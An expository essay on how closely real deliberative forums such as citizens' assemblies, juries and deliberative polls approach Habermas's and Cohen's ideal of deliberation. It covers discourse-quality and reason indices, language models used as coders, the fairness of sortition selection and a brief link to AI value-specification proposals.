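# How closely real deliberation approximates ideal deliberation

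## What ideal deliberation requires and what a real forum is

Ideal deliberation is a hypothetical discussion in which everyone affected by a decision can take part equally, nobody is coerced, and only reasons determine the outcome. Several moral and political theories count a norm as justified if people would agree to it after such a discussion. No such discussion has ever taken place. Real forums include juries, citizens' assemblies, deliberative polls and other organised discussions, and social scientists have studied many of them through surveys, recordings and experiments. How close these forums come to the ideal is largely a question of fact, but answering it requires first settling what the ideal demands and what counts as being close to it.

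### Habermas's rules of discourse

The best-known version of the ideal comes from Jürgen Habermas (1929–2026), a German philosopher and social theorist. In his sense of the word, people enter a "discourse" when an understanding they relied on breaks down and they try to restore or replace it by giving one another reasons. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* lists the rules he suggests for discourse, an incomplete set borrowed from Robert Alexy's theory of practical discourse. Everyone able to speak and act may take part. Everyone may introduce or question any assertion, and express attitudes, desires and needs. No coercion, internal or external, may keep a speaker from using these rights. Internal coercion would include fear that keeps a person silent although no one has told her to be.

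The rules of discourse are part of a test for norms. Under the discourse principle in Habermas (1998), a norm can claim to be valid only if everyone concerned could agree to it as participants in a practical discourse. For moral norms he adds a principle of universalization, which says that everyone concerned must be able to freely accept the foreseeable effects that general observance of the norm would have on each person's interests and values. He at first hoped to derive this second principle logically from the rules of discourse and a minimal idea of what justifying a norm involves. Hardly any of his readers, friendly or hostile, think the derivation works, and he later offered the principle more modestly, as the hypothesis that best explains moral justification.

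The word "could" in the discourse principle means that a norm can pass without an actual agreement. But on the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's reading, Habermas meant universalization to be something real people do together, by putting a norm to everyone else and finding out whether they accept it, rather than something a philosopher works out alone. No discussion can include everyone a norm affects, so Habermas has to let participants argue on behalf of absent people by imagining their point of view. Critics have asked how much discussing together then differs from thinking alone. Every forum with a few dozen or a few hundred members has the same problem.

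### Cohen's ideal procedure

The American philosopher Joshua Cohen (1989), in *Deliberation and Democratic Legitimacy*, gives the ideal a more institutional form. He argues that a collective decision is legitimate only if it could be the object of "free and reasoned agreement among equals", and he attaches conditions to each part of that phrase.

For Cohen, deliberation is free if the participants regard themselves as bound only by its results and preconditions. They must also suppose that they can act on what they decide, and treat having decided it as reason enough to do so. Deliberation is reasoned if people have to state their reasons for making, supporting or criticising a proposal, and expect those reasons, rather than anyone's power, to settle whether it is adopted. Participants are formally equal if anyone with the capacity to deliberate can put matters on the agenda, propose solutions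 and argue about them, and has an equal voice in the decision. They are substantively equal if the existing distribution of power and resources does not shape anyone's chance to contribute. Finally, the participants aim for a consensus based on reasons that persuade everyone committed to acting on the result.

Cohen accepts that even under ideal conditions, the reasons offered may fail to persuade everyone, in which case deliberation ends with a vote under some form of majority rule. A forum that splits 60 to 40 has not reached the agreement that Habermas's test requires, but the split alone does not mean it departed from Cohen's procedure.

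Most real forums depart from the ideal in other respects by design. The organisers usually fix the question before the members arrive, so the members do not set the agenda. Many forums only advise a government, so their members cannot assume they will be able to act on what they decide.

### Standards that no discussion meets

Neither philosopher claims that such discussions occur. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas (1929—2026)* describes Habermas's ideal as counterfactual. People who argue seriously must presume that the conditions hold well enough for the outcome to count as valid, but actual discussions never fully meet them. If someone discovers that the organisers shut out a relevant speaker, or that a participant gave in to a threat, the presumption fails and the outcome comes into doubt. To satisfy universalization in full, participants would need unlimited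 time, complete knowledge and no illusions about their own interests. On this account, even agreement after a very good discussion does not guarantee that a norm is valid, though it is a good indication. Habermas compared rational discourses to "islands in the ocean of everyday praxis", a line quoted in *Disentangling Diversity in Deliberative Democracy* (Bächtiger, Niemeyer and colleagues, 2010).

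*Josh Cohen on Deliberation and Power* (Farrell, 2009) quotes at length a later essay in which Cohen writes that his own account and Habermas's both have inequalities of power "stipulated away" for the sake of the model. Actual arrangements have to secure what the model assumes, which requires background freedoms of expression and association, and parties who cannot simply walk away. A firm that can move its investment elsewhere at almost no cost is unlikely to accept the discipline of arguing about labour standards with workers as its equals. Cohen grants that people may need some rough balance of power before they will listen to reasons at all, but he treats this as a condition for pursuing the ideal sensibly, not as an objection to the ideal. That seems right as philosophy, but it means that a forum can run faultlessly even when the parties with the most power over the matter were free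 to stay away.

### Five conditions and the signs that they have failed

The two accounts reduce to five conditions against which real forums can be checked. Inclusion and equal voice come directly from Habermas's rules and Cohen's formal equality. Freedom from pressure combines the ban on coercion with Cohen's demand that power outside the room should not shape what happens inside it. Both accounts require decision by reasons. Balanced information comes from them less directly. It is needed because members of a real forum, unlike ideal participants, don't already know everything relevant, so somebody has to choose what they read and whom they hear.

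| Condition | What the ideal asks | Observable sign of failure |
|---|---|---|
| Inclusion | Everyone whom the decision affects can take part | Members differ from the affected population in education, income, age or prior opinion, or some affected groups never receive an invitation |
| Balanced information | Members can learn the relevant facts and the best case for each position | Briefing papers or expert panels leave out a position that many informed people hold |
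| Equal voice | Everyone has the same chance to raise a matter, question a claim or state a need | A few members take most of the speaking time, or the group passes over what lower-status members say |
| Freedom from pressure | Nobody agrees or keeps silent out of fear, deference or hope of reward | Members back a conclusion in the room and reject it in a private questionnaire |
| Decision by reasons | The arguments determine the result | Opinions move towards the initial view of the majority or of high-status members, whatever arguments the group has heard |

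These signs are more reliable evidence of failure than of success. If members vote one way in public and answer another way in private, something other than conviction influenced the vote. Even if the two match, pressure may have affected what people were willing to say earlier. The sign for decision by reasons is the least reliable of the five, because a group may move towards its majority because the majority had the better arguments. To tell whether that happened, a researcher has to know what the group heard as well as where it ended up.

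Habermas also requires participants to be sincere, but the table omits this requirement because observers cannot reliably tell whether people mean what they say. Bächtiger and colleagues explain that the Discourse Quality Index, a scheme for coding speeches against Habermas's standards, leaves out sincerity because guesses about it might have distorted the measurements.

Theorists also disagree about what should count as a reason. Some follow the strict Habermasian tradition, while others use a looser standard that admits rhetoric, testimony and storytelling, and sometimes drops the demand for sincerity. The looser standard arose partly in response to critics such as Lynn Sanders and Iris Marion Young, who objected that dispassionate argument suits a privileged few. A forum full of personal stories may therefore score badly on the strict standard and well on the looser one. Bächtiger and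 colleagues warn that if nearly all communication counts as deliberation, some manipulation may count too.

### The main kinds of forum

"Forum" here means any organised discussion that researchers have compared with ideal deliberation, whether its purpose is to give advice, make decisions or only serve as an experiment. The kinds of forum differ a good deal in size, length and output.

The political scientist James Fishkin devised the *deliberative poll*. Organisers survey a random sample, usually a few hundred people, send them briefing materials and bring them together for a day or a weekend. *Beyond Polarization* (2026) describes a format that combines moderated small groups with plenary sessions. Participants question experts in the plenaries and answer the survey again in private at the end. The poll produces figures for opinion before and after the deliberation, and the group does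 not have to reach agreement.

A *citizens' assembly* is usually smaller and takes longer. Organisers draw about 50 to 160 members by lot, commonly with quotas for characteristics such as age, sex and region. The members meet over several days or weekends, hear witnesses, and vote on written recommendations to a government or parliament.

The *consensus conference* developed in Denmark in the 1980s as a way for lay people to judge new technology. A panel of perhaps 10 to 25 people prepares over a couple of weekends, questions experts in public for a few days, and writes a joint report.

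*Juries* make binding decisions rather than give advice. Most have six or twelve members, who may deliberate for less than an hour or for several days, and the law fixes how many of them must agree. Courts seldom let researchers into the jury room, so much of the detailed evidence comes from *mock juries*. These are experimental groups that hear a staged or recorded trial and then deliberate, often for an hour or so, to reach a verdict with no legal force.

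*Laboratory groups* are often smaller still, with three to six people who talk for under an hour about a task the experimenter chose. They look least like public decision-making, but they let an experimenter change one thing, such as the share of members who must agree, and hold the rest fixed.

Some township governments in China have also used deliberative polls to rank local spending projects. The format is nearly the same as elsewhere, but China lacks the free expression and association that Cohen requires. These polls are therefore a useful test of how much a forum depends on its political setting.

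No format protects all five conditions equally. A deliberative poll ends with a private questionnaire, which shields members from pressure but produces no conclusion they have jointly agreed to. A consensus conference produces a joint conclusion, but having to write a single report gives the panel a reason to smooth over disagreement. A jury's verdict has real consequences, which may make jurors think more carefully, but the law tightly limits what they may hear and which question they may answer.

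### Two meanings of "approximates"

In *Deliberative Distortions?*, the survey researchers Luskin, Sood and colleagues (2022) define a *full-consideration attitude* as the view on a policy that a person would hold with unlimited information and unlimited reflection on that information. Good deliberation should bring each person to this attitude, though nobody can observe it. It belongs to a single person, unlike the agreement in Habermas's discourse principle. People who all held full-consideration attitudes might still want different things, and they would then have to vote, as Cohen's participants do.

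A forum can approximate ideal deliberation in two senses. Its conditions can be close to the ideal ones, such as a representative membership, fair briefings and evenly shared speaking time, or its result can be close to the one an ideal discussion would have reached. In *Democracy and the Real Speech Situation*, David Estlund (2006) notes that close conditions would be a natural reason to believe that the result is close too. He then argues against the advice many readers take from this, that real political communication should mirror the ideal as far as possible.

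Estlund's argument relies on what economists call the problem of the second best. When a good outcome depends on several conditions and one of them has failed, departing from another may offset the failure, so keeping all the others in place is not always best. Estlund is mainly concerned with politics at large. If one side in a dispute uses its power to skew the debate, disruptive protest may serve the ideal's purposes better than calmly exchanging reasons, which may leave the result skewed. He accepts mirroring for formal political deliberation, where rules and a moderator can get most people to comply. Many forums are closer to that setting than to a street demonstration, so his objection applies less strongly to them.

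The underlying logic still applies inside a forum. In an invented case, ten residents discuss a proposed landfill site, and after ideal deliberation six would oppose it and four would support it. The actual briefing paper omits the risk to groundwater, so two of the six opponents switch to supporting the site. A local notable who dislikes the scheme then browbeats two supporters into opposing it, and the vote is six to four against, the same as under ideal deliberation. If a good moderator had silenced the notable, the conditions would have been closer to the ideal in one respect and worse in none, but the vote would have been six to four in favour. With the notable silenced, the organisers would also have to add the groundwater risk to the briefing to get the ideal result.

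The opposite mismatch is also possible. A bullied and badly informed panel may reject a plainly terrible proposal, as an ideal panel would. *Change for the Better* addresses a related gap in the case for deliberative reform. Even if deliberation is attractive in theory and changes opinions in practice, it does not follow that the changes are improvements.

Researchers can mostly observe a forum's conditions and how opinions change. They can count speakers, compare members with the population and check public votes against private answers. Because they cannot compare a forum's verdict with the one ideal deliberation would reach, anyone who claims that the two are close needs an argument beyond these observations.

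### Why the question arises for AI

Some proposals for artificial intelligence depend on a similar hypothetical procedure. In *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom discusses *indirect normativity*, which means specifying what an AI should value by naming a procedure that would find the answer, instead of stating the answer. *Indirect normativity*, an entry by Pablo on the Effective Altruism Forum, gives the example of referring to what a rational agent would value under idealised conditions. Bostrom motivates the approach by arguing that people in every earlier age held moral beliefs that now look badly mistaken, and that designers who wrote today's values directly into a powerful system would probably include today's mistakes.

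The best-known example is *coherent extrapolated volition*, a proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. Roughly, an AI would act on what humanity would want if people knew more, thought faster and had developed further together, to the extent that those wants converge. The proposal has a social side, since people would develop together, but it is not a discussion under Habermas's rules. No one can run the procedure to find the answer, which is also a problem for his test and Cohen's.

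People who must set norms for AI in the meantime might convene a citizens' assembly or a deliberative poll and treat its verdict as an estimate of what ideal deliberation would conclude. Good conditions can justify a forum in other ways, for instance by giving the public a fair say. But the verdict is useful as an estimate only to the extent that it is close to the ideal result, and an AI system that acts on the verdict will also act on any errors in it.

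## Measuring the quality of deliberation

Researchers have two main instruments for measuring how close a forum came to ideal deliberation. For the Discourse Quality Index (DQI), coders read a transcript and grade each speech. The Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) instead uses members' answers to private questionnaires, which researchers compare to see whether people who share reasons also share conclusions.

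### Grading speeches

In *Measuring Political Deliberation*, Steenbergen, Bächtiger and colleagues (2003) built the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) from Habermas's rules of discourse. Coders analyze a debate speech by speech. A speech is whatever one person says at one point in the debate, and an interruption counts as a separate speech. Coders first look for a demand, a proposal about what the body should or should not decide, and skip clarifying questions and remarks on other subjects. They then code each speech that contains a demand in seven categories.

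| Category | Codes |
|---|---|
| Participation | 0: the speaker complains of an interruption, or a formal decision cuts the speech off; 1: normal participation |
| Level of justification | 0: no reason; 1: a reason without a clear link to the demand, or only illustrations; 2: one complete justification; 3: two or more complete justifications |
| Content of justification | 0: mentions the interests of a group; 1: neutral; 2a: appeals to the greatest good of the greatest number; 2b: appeals to helping the least advantaged |
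| Respect for the groups a policy would help | 0: only negative statements; 1: nothing explicitly negative or positive; 2: at least one positive statement |
| Respect for other people's demands | The same three codes |
| Respect for counterarguments | 0: ignores them; 1: mentions them but runs them down; 2: mentions them neutrally; 3: grants that they have value |
| Constructive politics | 0: holds to a position; 1: offers a compromise that belongs on another agenda; 2: offers a compromise that fits the current agenda |

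A speech can receive more than one code for content because many speakers mention both a group's interests and the common good. Coders do not score respect for demands when the speaker plainly agrees with the demand under discussion, and they do not score respect for counterarguments when nobody has raised or anticipated one.

Suppose a town council is debating whether to close its high street to cars, and a councillor says: "We should close the street on Saturdays. Without the traffic it would be quieter, so the people who live above the shops could sleep in. The traders worry that their customers will stay away, and that's a fair point, so let's try it for six months and then look at the takings. The whole town would be better off."

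Nobody interrupts her, so she gets a 1 for participation. Her argument from traffic to noise to sleep is one complete justification, so she gets a 2 for level of justification. She gets two scores for content, a 0 because she mentions residents and traders and a 2a because she appeals to the good of the whole town. She says nothing explicitly good or bad about the residents whom the policy would help, or about the rival demand to leave the street open, so each of those gets a 1. She gets a 3 for taking the traders' objection seriously and a 2 for offering a compromise that the council could adopt immediately. A second coder might treat the six-month trial as a separate demand with a complete reason of its own, and raise her level of justification to 3.

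Steenbergen and colleagues calculate a single score by adding up the categories that vary between speeches and tend to rise and fall together. In the debate they tested, these were level of justification, respect for groups, and whether the speaker appealed to the common good (yes or no), for a maximum of 6. The councillor would score 2 + 1 + 1 = 4, with no points for her answer to the traders or her compromise, which are arguably the most deliberative parts of the speech.

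That debate took place in the British House of Commons on 27 February 1998, lasted about five hours and concerned the government's priorities for women. Marco Steenbergen and his co-author Jürg Steiner coded it separately. They picked out the same 56 relevant speeches and agreed on 461 of 504 judgments, or 91.5%. That figure slightly overstates their reliability, because a third of the judgments were about participation, mentioning group interests and constructive politics, and every speech got the same code for each of these. On the other 336 judgments, they agreed 87% of the time.

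The two coders agreed least often on level of justification, where their codes matched for 73% of the speeches. Cohen's kappa, which adjusts for agreement expected by chance (0 is chance level and 1 is perfect agreement), was 0.615 for this category, which is substantial agreement by the usual convention. Kappa was lower, at 0.559, for respect for counterarguments, which both coders thought applied to only five speeches. The coders had also helped write the rules, so outsiders using the same rules might well agree less.

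The speeches averaged 3.98 out of 6, although no MP offered a compromise. The total excludes respect for other people's demands because, in the nine speeches with codes in all the relevant categories, it went down as the other scores went up. Steenbergen and colleagues suggest that British party competition may explain this, since both parties had reason to stress their differences soon after a change of government, but it is hard to tell from nine speeches.

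### What the codes leave out

The DQI does not measure sincerity, which coders cannot observe. Steenbergen and colleagues acknowledge that it also misses tone of voice, gesture, humour and the substance of what people argue. A well-reasoned argument gets the same code whether its premise is true or false. A case made only of illustrations gets a 1 for justification, so members who argue from personal experience are likely to score low.

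The scheme mainly measures one of the five conditions for ideal deliberation, decision by reasons. Its only check on equal voice is crude, because an interruption lowers the participation code only if the speaker objects to it or a formal decision caused it. The scheme doesn't check inclusion or balanced information. This may not matter much for a parliament, where the members are already present and have their own sources, but it leaves out much of what could go wrong in a citizens' forum.

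Stromer-Galley (2007), in *Measuring Deliberation's Content*, proposed a coding scheme for groups of citizens. Besides reasoned opinions, her coders record whether people cite sources, disagree, take part equally, keep to the topic and respond to one another. She applied the scheme to discussions from a project in which 568 Pittsburgh residents met in groups of 5 to 12 to discuss what to do about the city's half-empty public schools. The participants gave reasons fairly often, but not always about the question they had come to discuss. DQI coders would have missed this problem because they exclude off-topic talk.

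### The missing pass mark

A researcher can use the DQI to rank debates but not to tell whether any of them was good. The political theorist John Dryzek made this objection in 2007, writing that "the index is just a comparative measure", and the political scientists Bächtiger and Lindell start from his remark. They accept that an absolute standard may be unattainable, because someone would have to decide how often speakers must give complete justifications before a whole debate counts as reasoned. Instead, they use one of the best debates that anyone has coded as a benchmark and compare others with it.

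Bächtiger and Lindell's best case is a 1990s debate on a new language article for the Swiss constitution. Politicians debated in committee, behind closed doors, on a subject that did not much divide the parties, and they wanted a solution that every language group could accept. Independent coders had picked out four of the sessions as close to deliberative ideals. Bächtiger and Lindell compare this debate with a large set of parliamentary debates from Switzerland, Germany, Britain and the United States, and with thirteen discussion groups from Europolis, a 2009 deliberative poll on migration that brought citizens from across Europe to Brussels. They use a version of the DQI that adds a fifth level of justification, "in-depth", above the original four.

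| Debate | Speeches coded | Sophisticated or in-depth justification | Appeal to the common good | Explicit respect for counterarguments | No respect for counterarguments |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swiss committee, four best sessions | 100 | 68% | 31% | 39% | 7% |
| Swiss committee, overall | 158 | 53% | 22% | 26% | 10% |
| Parliaments in four countries | 4,805 | 39% | 15% | 12% | 24% |
| Europolis citizens | 943 | 10% | 16% | 16% | 4% |

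The citizens justified their demands much less fully than the politicians did, but they were far less often disrespectful. (The percentages for respect in parliaments add up to about 107 in the original, so at least one of them is slightly wrong, but the error is too small to explain the gap in disrespect between the two groups.) Bächtiger and Lindell doubt that one standard should apply to both groups, since politicians have staff and time to prepare. They also suggest that a public debate in parliament serves a different purpose from a committee meeting, since its speakers should argue their case in full and nobody expects them to reflect or give way.

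The benchmark gives a DQI score some meaning, and it is reassuring that the sessions coders had judged good overall also scored well in each category. But it is still a comparison with another real debate. If the Swiss committee fell far short of ideal deliberation, a forum that matched it would too. Even in the four best sessions, about a third of the speeches lacked a sophisticated justification, and no one knows what the proportion would be under ideal conditions, where people might leave out reasons that everybody already accepted.

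### Language models as coders

Bosley (2024) notes in *Towards Qualitative Measurement at Scale* that coding one debate by hand can take several weeks, which helps explain why coded data from citizens' forums are scarce. Bosley had several language models code speeches from the US Congress that experts had already coded on the DQI. With each model at its best setting, the models matched the experts' codes between 54% and 68% of the time. Showing a model 25 to 50 coded examples generally improved its performance, but on level of justification some models got worse as the number of examples increased.

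Bosley describes the results as comparable to human coding, but no second human coded the same speeches. The claim depends on a rough conversion that treats an average error of one code as good human agreement on a scale from 0 to 4. Only one category in Bosley's code table uses that scale. Participation has only two codes, so an error of one is the largest possible. The table also departs from the original scheme. It codes content of justification from "lack of facts" to "balanced consideration", while coders in 2003 recorded whose interests the speaker appealed to. Some of the mismatch between models and experts may come from that difference rather than from misreading.

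Shizgal, Keinan and colleagues (2026), in *From DQI to C-DQI*, used newer models to score 100 committee transcripts from the Knesset, the Israeli parliament. They tried an adapted DQI alongside four model-written codebooks: one based on academic literature on deliberation, two on other Knesset transcripts and one on both kinds of source. They also merged the two transcript-based codebooks into a third and edited it by hand. The models agreed with one another more when they used the codebooks drawn from transcripts. To check validity, the team had a separate model judge every run of three turns as good or bad deliberation, and human annotators validated those judgments. Scores from all the codebooks correlated with this measure at above 0.58, which is a moderate relationship, and the measure itself rests mostly on another model's judgments. Shizgal and colleagues note that agreement between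 models does not establish that the models are right.

Other researchers already use such scores as results. *Improving Group Deliberation through AI-Guided Self-Reflection* (2026) uses a model to grade every message in its group discussions on an adapted DQI, and humans checked a random sample of 108 messages. These checks matter because a model that codes one kind of text well may do badly on another. In *How AI Coders Discuss, Disagree, and Reach Consensus*, Kim and Mitchell (2026) had models code several sets of qualitative data and debate their differences. Accuracy depended on the length of the codebook, the similarity of the data and how much the models disagreed, and the models adapted poorly to context. DQI coders constantly need context, for example because they may credit a speaker with a link she never stated, as long as everyone in the room would have understood it.

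### Comparing reasons with conclusions

Niemeyer, Veri and colleagues (2023), in *How Deliberation Happens*, object to the DQI on different grounds. Speakers can justify their demands and treat one another with respect without the group ever weighing all the relevant considerations. The DRI is meant to detect whether it has. (André Bächtiger is an author of both indices, and Dryzek is an author of the second.)

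Before and after the forum, each member privately sorts some 20 to 40 statements about the issue from "most agree" to "most disagree". These statements, called considerations, include values and personal concerns as well as factual beliefs. Each member also ranks the policy options, usually fewer than ten. For every pair of members, the researchers calculate two correlations. The first, *x*, measures how similarly the two people sorted the statements, and the second, *y*, how similarly they ranked the options. Both run from −1 (opposite orders) to 1 (the same order). If *x* equals *y*, the two agree about policy exactly as much as they agree about the considerations. The pair's inconsistency is the distance on a graph from the point (*x*, *y*) to the line *x* = *y*, which is |*x* − *y*|/√2.

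In an invented example, three residents, Ana, Ben and Chloe, rank five statements and four options for the high street, fewer than in a real questionnaire. Ana's ranks for the statements are 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, Ben's are 2, 1, 3, 4, 5 and Chloe's are 3, 5, 4, 1, 2. For the options (close the street all week, close it at weekends, widen the pavements, change nothing), Ana's ranks are 1, 2, 3, 4, Ben's are 3, 4, 2, 1 and Chloe's are 4, 3, 1, 2. Ana and Ben see the street in almost the same way (*x* = 0.9) but want nearly opposite things done about it (*y* = −0.8), so their distance is 1.7/√2, or 1.20. During the discussion, Ben notices that his own concerns about traffic favour closing the street, so he changes his ranks for the options to 1, 2, 4, 3, while all other ranks stay the same.

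| Pair | *x* | *y* before | Distance before | *y* after | Distance after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ana and Ben | 0.9 | −0.8 | 1.20 | 0.8 | 0.07 |
| Ana and Chloe | −0.6 | −0.8 | 0.14 | −0.8 | 0.14 |
| Ben and Chloe | −0.8 | 0.6 | 0.99 | −1.0 | 0.14 |
| Average | −0.17 | −0.33 | 0.78 | −0.33 | 0.12 |

The average distance falls from 0.78 to 0.12, although the three's average agreement about the options stays just as low as before. Ana and Chloe were consistent from the start, because they disagreed about both the considerations and the options.

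The researchers calculate the DRI by combining the distances for all the pairs a member belongs to into an individual score, on which higher means more consistent, and then averaging the individual scores for the group. Random answers give a group score near 0, and most forums fall between 0 and 1. A strongly negative score would mean that people drew opposite conclusions from the same considerations. *deliberr* (Kreia Umbelino and Veri, 2026), the manual for a software package that computes the index, gives both an original formula and an "adjusted" one, which is now the default. Scores from different studies are therefore comparable only if the researchers used the same formula and, strictly speaking, the same questionnaire. The package can also shuffle the answers thousands of times to test whether a group's score could have arisen by chance.

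The most striking real case is a citizens' jury in Far North Queensland, Australia, on the future of the Bloomfield Track, a rough road through the World Heritage-listed Daintree rainforest. Twelve jurors sorted statements, such as one that erosion from the track was permanently damaging the coral reefs below it, and ranked five options, from laying bitumen to closing the road and restoring the land. At the start they agreed about the considerations much more than their rankings suggested, and the group score was −0.07. Niemeyer and colleagues blame this mismatch on misleading claims by both environmental and development interests, which had split people into camps that their own concerns did not justify. By the end the score was 0.49. The researchers call the case extreme, and most groups start from a higher score.

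### Nineteen forums

The Bloomfield jury is one of 19 forums that Niemeyer and colleagues compare, and the score rose in 16 of them. On average, taking part in a forum raised a member's score by 0.113, which is considerable on a scale that usually runs from 0 to 1. One of the studies, in Uppsala, Sweden, included a control group that filled in the questionnaire at the same two times without deliberating. Only the two deliberating groups improved their scores, so answering the same questions twice is unlikely to explain the gain.

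Group building made the most difference. The researchers rate it on a five-level scale. At the third level, organisers tell members the principles for a good discussion, and at the fourth, members work out their own. The fifth level adds mindfulness training and occurs in only one forum. Each step up the scale went with an average gain of about 0.076, though the gains were uneven. Contrary to expectation, longer forums did not do better. Members' age, sex and education made little difference.

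The complexity of the issue had no clear effect by itself, but it lowered the quality of deliberation in groups that had done little group building. Planned impact on policy also had no clear effect by itself. Forums with more planned impact tended to score higher on simpler issues and lower on complex ones. The evidence for this pattern is thin, since the difference was statistically significant only between the highest and lowest levels of impact. The lower scores on complex issues may have arisen because members began to act strategically when they had something to win. This explanation fits one forum on climate change, where the most committed climate sceptics behaved strategically while decision-makers were present, and left when they realised they would not prevail.

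These results come from the 387 of 722 participants who answered the surveys. If bored or unhappy participants were less likely to fill in the final questionnaire, the average gain is too high. All 19 forums took place in Western countries. Organisers chose how much group building to do, and those who did the most may have run better forums in other ways. With so few forums, a statistical model cannot fully separate the effect of group building from those other differences, so the finding about group building is promising but not conclusive.

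### What a rising score proves

A group might become more consistent without having reasoned better. Niemeyer and colleagues consider several ways this could happen. If members simply fell in with the majority on the options, their rankings would converge while their considerations stayed apart, and the score would drop. If they conformed on both, it would rise, but the plots also show pairs moving towards the line while still disagreeing about both. Members answer in private, so they gain nothing by pretending. (Pressure during the discussion could still have changed what they sincerely believe.)

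The more difficult possibility is that everyone adopts a single way of framing the issue, supplied by the experts or organisers. Niemeyer and colleagues reply that such a frame would need to be unusually comprehensive and persuasive to win over people who had heard advocates from several sides, and that they found no sign of one in their data. They also see nothing wrong with members accepting an expert's framework after reflection. This reply is reasonable for a forum with balanced information, but it assumes that the information is balanced. If the briefing on a landfill site omitted the risk to groundwater, members could reason with complete consistency from everything else they had read. If the questionnaire also left out groundwater, the score would not reveal the omission.

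The climate forum's score improved when the sceptics walked out, even though losing the people who disagree most is a failure of inclusion by the standard of ideal deliberation.

The index also assumes that good reasoners should always be proportional, which is doubtful. Two jurors might agree on 29 statements about a rainforest road and differ only on whether anyone may ever build in a World Heritage area. If one of them regards that statement as decisive, they may rank the options in opposite orders without either having made a mistake, yet their distance would be large. A group whose members share the same false beliefs and preferences would have a distance of zero. The DRI measures how well a group's conclusions fit its reasons, which ideal deliberation would presumably improve, but it can't measure how close those conclusions are to the ones an ideal discussion would reach.

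### Could the theory fail a test?

In 2008 the political scientist Diana Mutz asked whether deliberative democracy is a falsifiable theory. Suppose a theorist predicts that deliberation makes people reason better, and a forum has no such effect. The theorist can reply that the discussion was not true deliberation. Since no actual discussion meets the ideal, that reply is always available, and the prediction can never be shown to be wrong.

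With an independent measure of how people deliberated, researchers can't dismiss a bad outcome by saying that no real deliberation took place. Steenbergen and colleagues intended the Discourse Quality Index (DQI) partly for this purpose. They leave open whether better discourse leads to better decisions, and propose using DQI scores as a predictor to find out. The 19-forum study partly meets the need for independence, because the researchers rated features such as group building separately from the outcome, and the Deliberative Reason Index (DRI) score could fail to rise, as happened in three forums. But these researchers also hope to learn from the DRI what makes a forum deliberative. If a rising score becomes the definition of deliberation, the claim that deliberation raises the score is true by definition.

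Niemeyer and colleagues suggest scoring the same forums on both indices. If groups with high DQI scores were no more consistent than groups with low ones, defenders of the theory could not easily blame the quality of the discussion. They would have to give up the prediction or argue that one of the indices measures the wrong thing.

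## Who takes part

A citizens' assembly has room for only a hundred or so of the people a decision affects, and its organisers try to compensate by drawing members at random. In a pure lottery for *k* places among *n* people, each person has the same chance, *k*/*n*, and on average every group gets seats in proportion to its size. Organisers can't run a pure lottery, because people can decline an invitation and most do. Instead, they invite people at random and pick the panel from those who volunteer.

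### One assembly from invitation to attendance

Climate Assembly UK's *The path to net zero* gives figures for nearly every stage of one such process. Six committees of the House of Commons commissioned the assembly in 2019 to consider how the UK should reach net zero greenhouse gas emissions by 2050. Parliament sent 80% of the invitations to random addresses across the country and 20% to random addresses in the most deprived areas, where fewer people tend to reply. Permanent residents aged 16 or over could volunteer, except elected politicians and some people who worked for them, for parties or for Parliament. Members received £150 per weekend, plus travel, hotel and any childcare costs.

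| Stage | Number |
|---|---|
| Households invited | 30,000 |
| Eligible people in those households (estimate) | 60,000 |
| Positive replies | 1,748 |
| People selected | 110 |
| Members at the first weekend | 108 |
| Members at the last weekend | 103 |

The organisers calculated their response rate of 5.8% by household. *Neutralizing Self-Selection Bias in Sampling for Sortition* (Flanigan, Gupta and colleagues, 2020) estimates that 60,000 people could have volunteered, of whom about 2.9% did (1,727 people in its data). By comparing the volunteers with a national survey, the paper also estimates that highly educated, older, urban, male and non-white people were more likely to volunteer.

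A computer then chose 110 people to match the population on age, gender, ethnicity, education, region, urban or rural residence, and concern about climate change. Five of the 110 were extra members from groups that were very small or more likely to drop out. The organisers used a reserve list to replace people who withdrew before the first weekend and one who withdrew just after it. *Near-Optimal Dropout-Robust Sortition* (2025) instead proposes an algorithm that allows for likely dropouts when it chooses the panel, so that the members who remain are still representative.

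The resulting assembly matched the population closely on demographics. People with few or no qualifications made up 36.1% of members and 36.3% of the population. It matched less closely on climate concern. People who were "not very concerned" held 14.8% of the seats but made up 9% of the population, and people who were "not at all concerned" held three seats, or 2.8%, but made up 5% of the population.

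The organisers could hardly have included more people who were unconcerned about climate change, because Flanigan and colleagues found only four in the entire pool of volunteers. If the unconcerned 5% had volunteered at the average rate, there would have been about 86. Some volunteers may have reported more concern to the organisers of a climate assembly than they would have to a pollster, but that is unlikely to explain a twentyfold gap. The three who took part were also unusual among unconcerned people in being willing to spend several weekends discussing climate change.

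### How an algorithm chooses the panel

Because the pool of volunteers is skewed, organisers who use quotas must give volunteers unequal chances of selection. If graduates are overrepresented in the pool, each non-graduate must have a better chance than each graduate for the panel to match the population. In *Fair algorithms for selecting citizens' assemblies*, Flanigan, Gölz and colleagues (2021) set out to make these chances as equal as the quotas allow.

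Suppose 14 people volunteer for a panel of two. The quotas require one graduate and one non-graduate, and one older and one younger person. The volunteers are eight older graduates, two younger graduates, two older non-graduates and two younger non-graduates. Only two kinds of panel meet the quotas: an older graduate with a younger non-graduate, or a younger graduate with an older non-graduate. If both kinds are equally likely, each older graduate has a 6.25% chance of a place and everyone else has 25%. If the first kind is chosen 80% of the time, each younger non-graduate has a 40% chance and everyone else has 10%. Any other split leaves some volunteers with less than a 10% chance.

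Flanigan and colleagues' algorithm, LEXIMIN, would produce the second split. It makes the lowest chance as high as possible, then the next lowest, and so on. With hundreds of volunteers there are too many possible panels to list, so the algorithm starts with a few that meet the quotas and calculates the fairest probability of drawing each. It then adds whichever new panel would improve fairness most, and repeats until no addition helps. The last step is a random draw from the collection.

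The Sortition Foundation, the non-profit that recruited Climate Assembly UK's members, had previously used an algorithm that picked people one by one while trying to avoid breaking a quota later. It usually found a valid panel but did not control each volunteer's chance of being picked. Flanigan and colleagues compared this method with LEXIMIN on ten real pools. In the largest, with 1,727 volunteers for 110 places, the average chance was 6.4%. The volunteer least likely to be picked had a chance of at most 0.03% under the old method, compared with 2.6% under LEXIMIN. The people the old method almost never picked had several characteristics that were over-represented in the pool, like the older graduates in the example.

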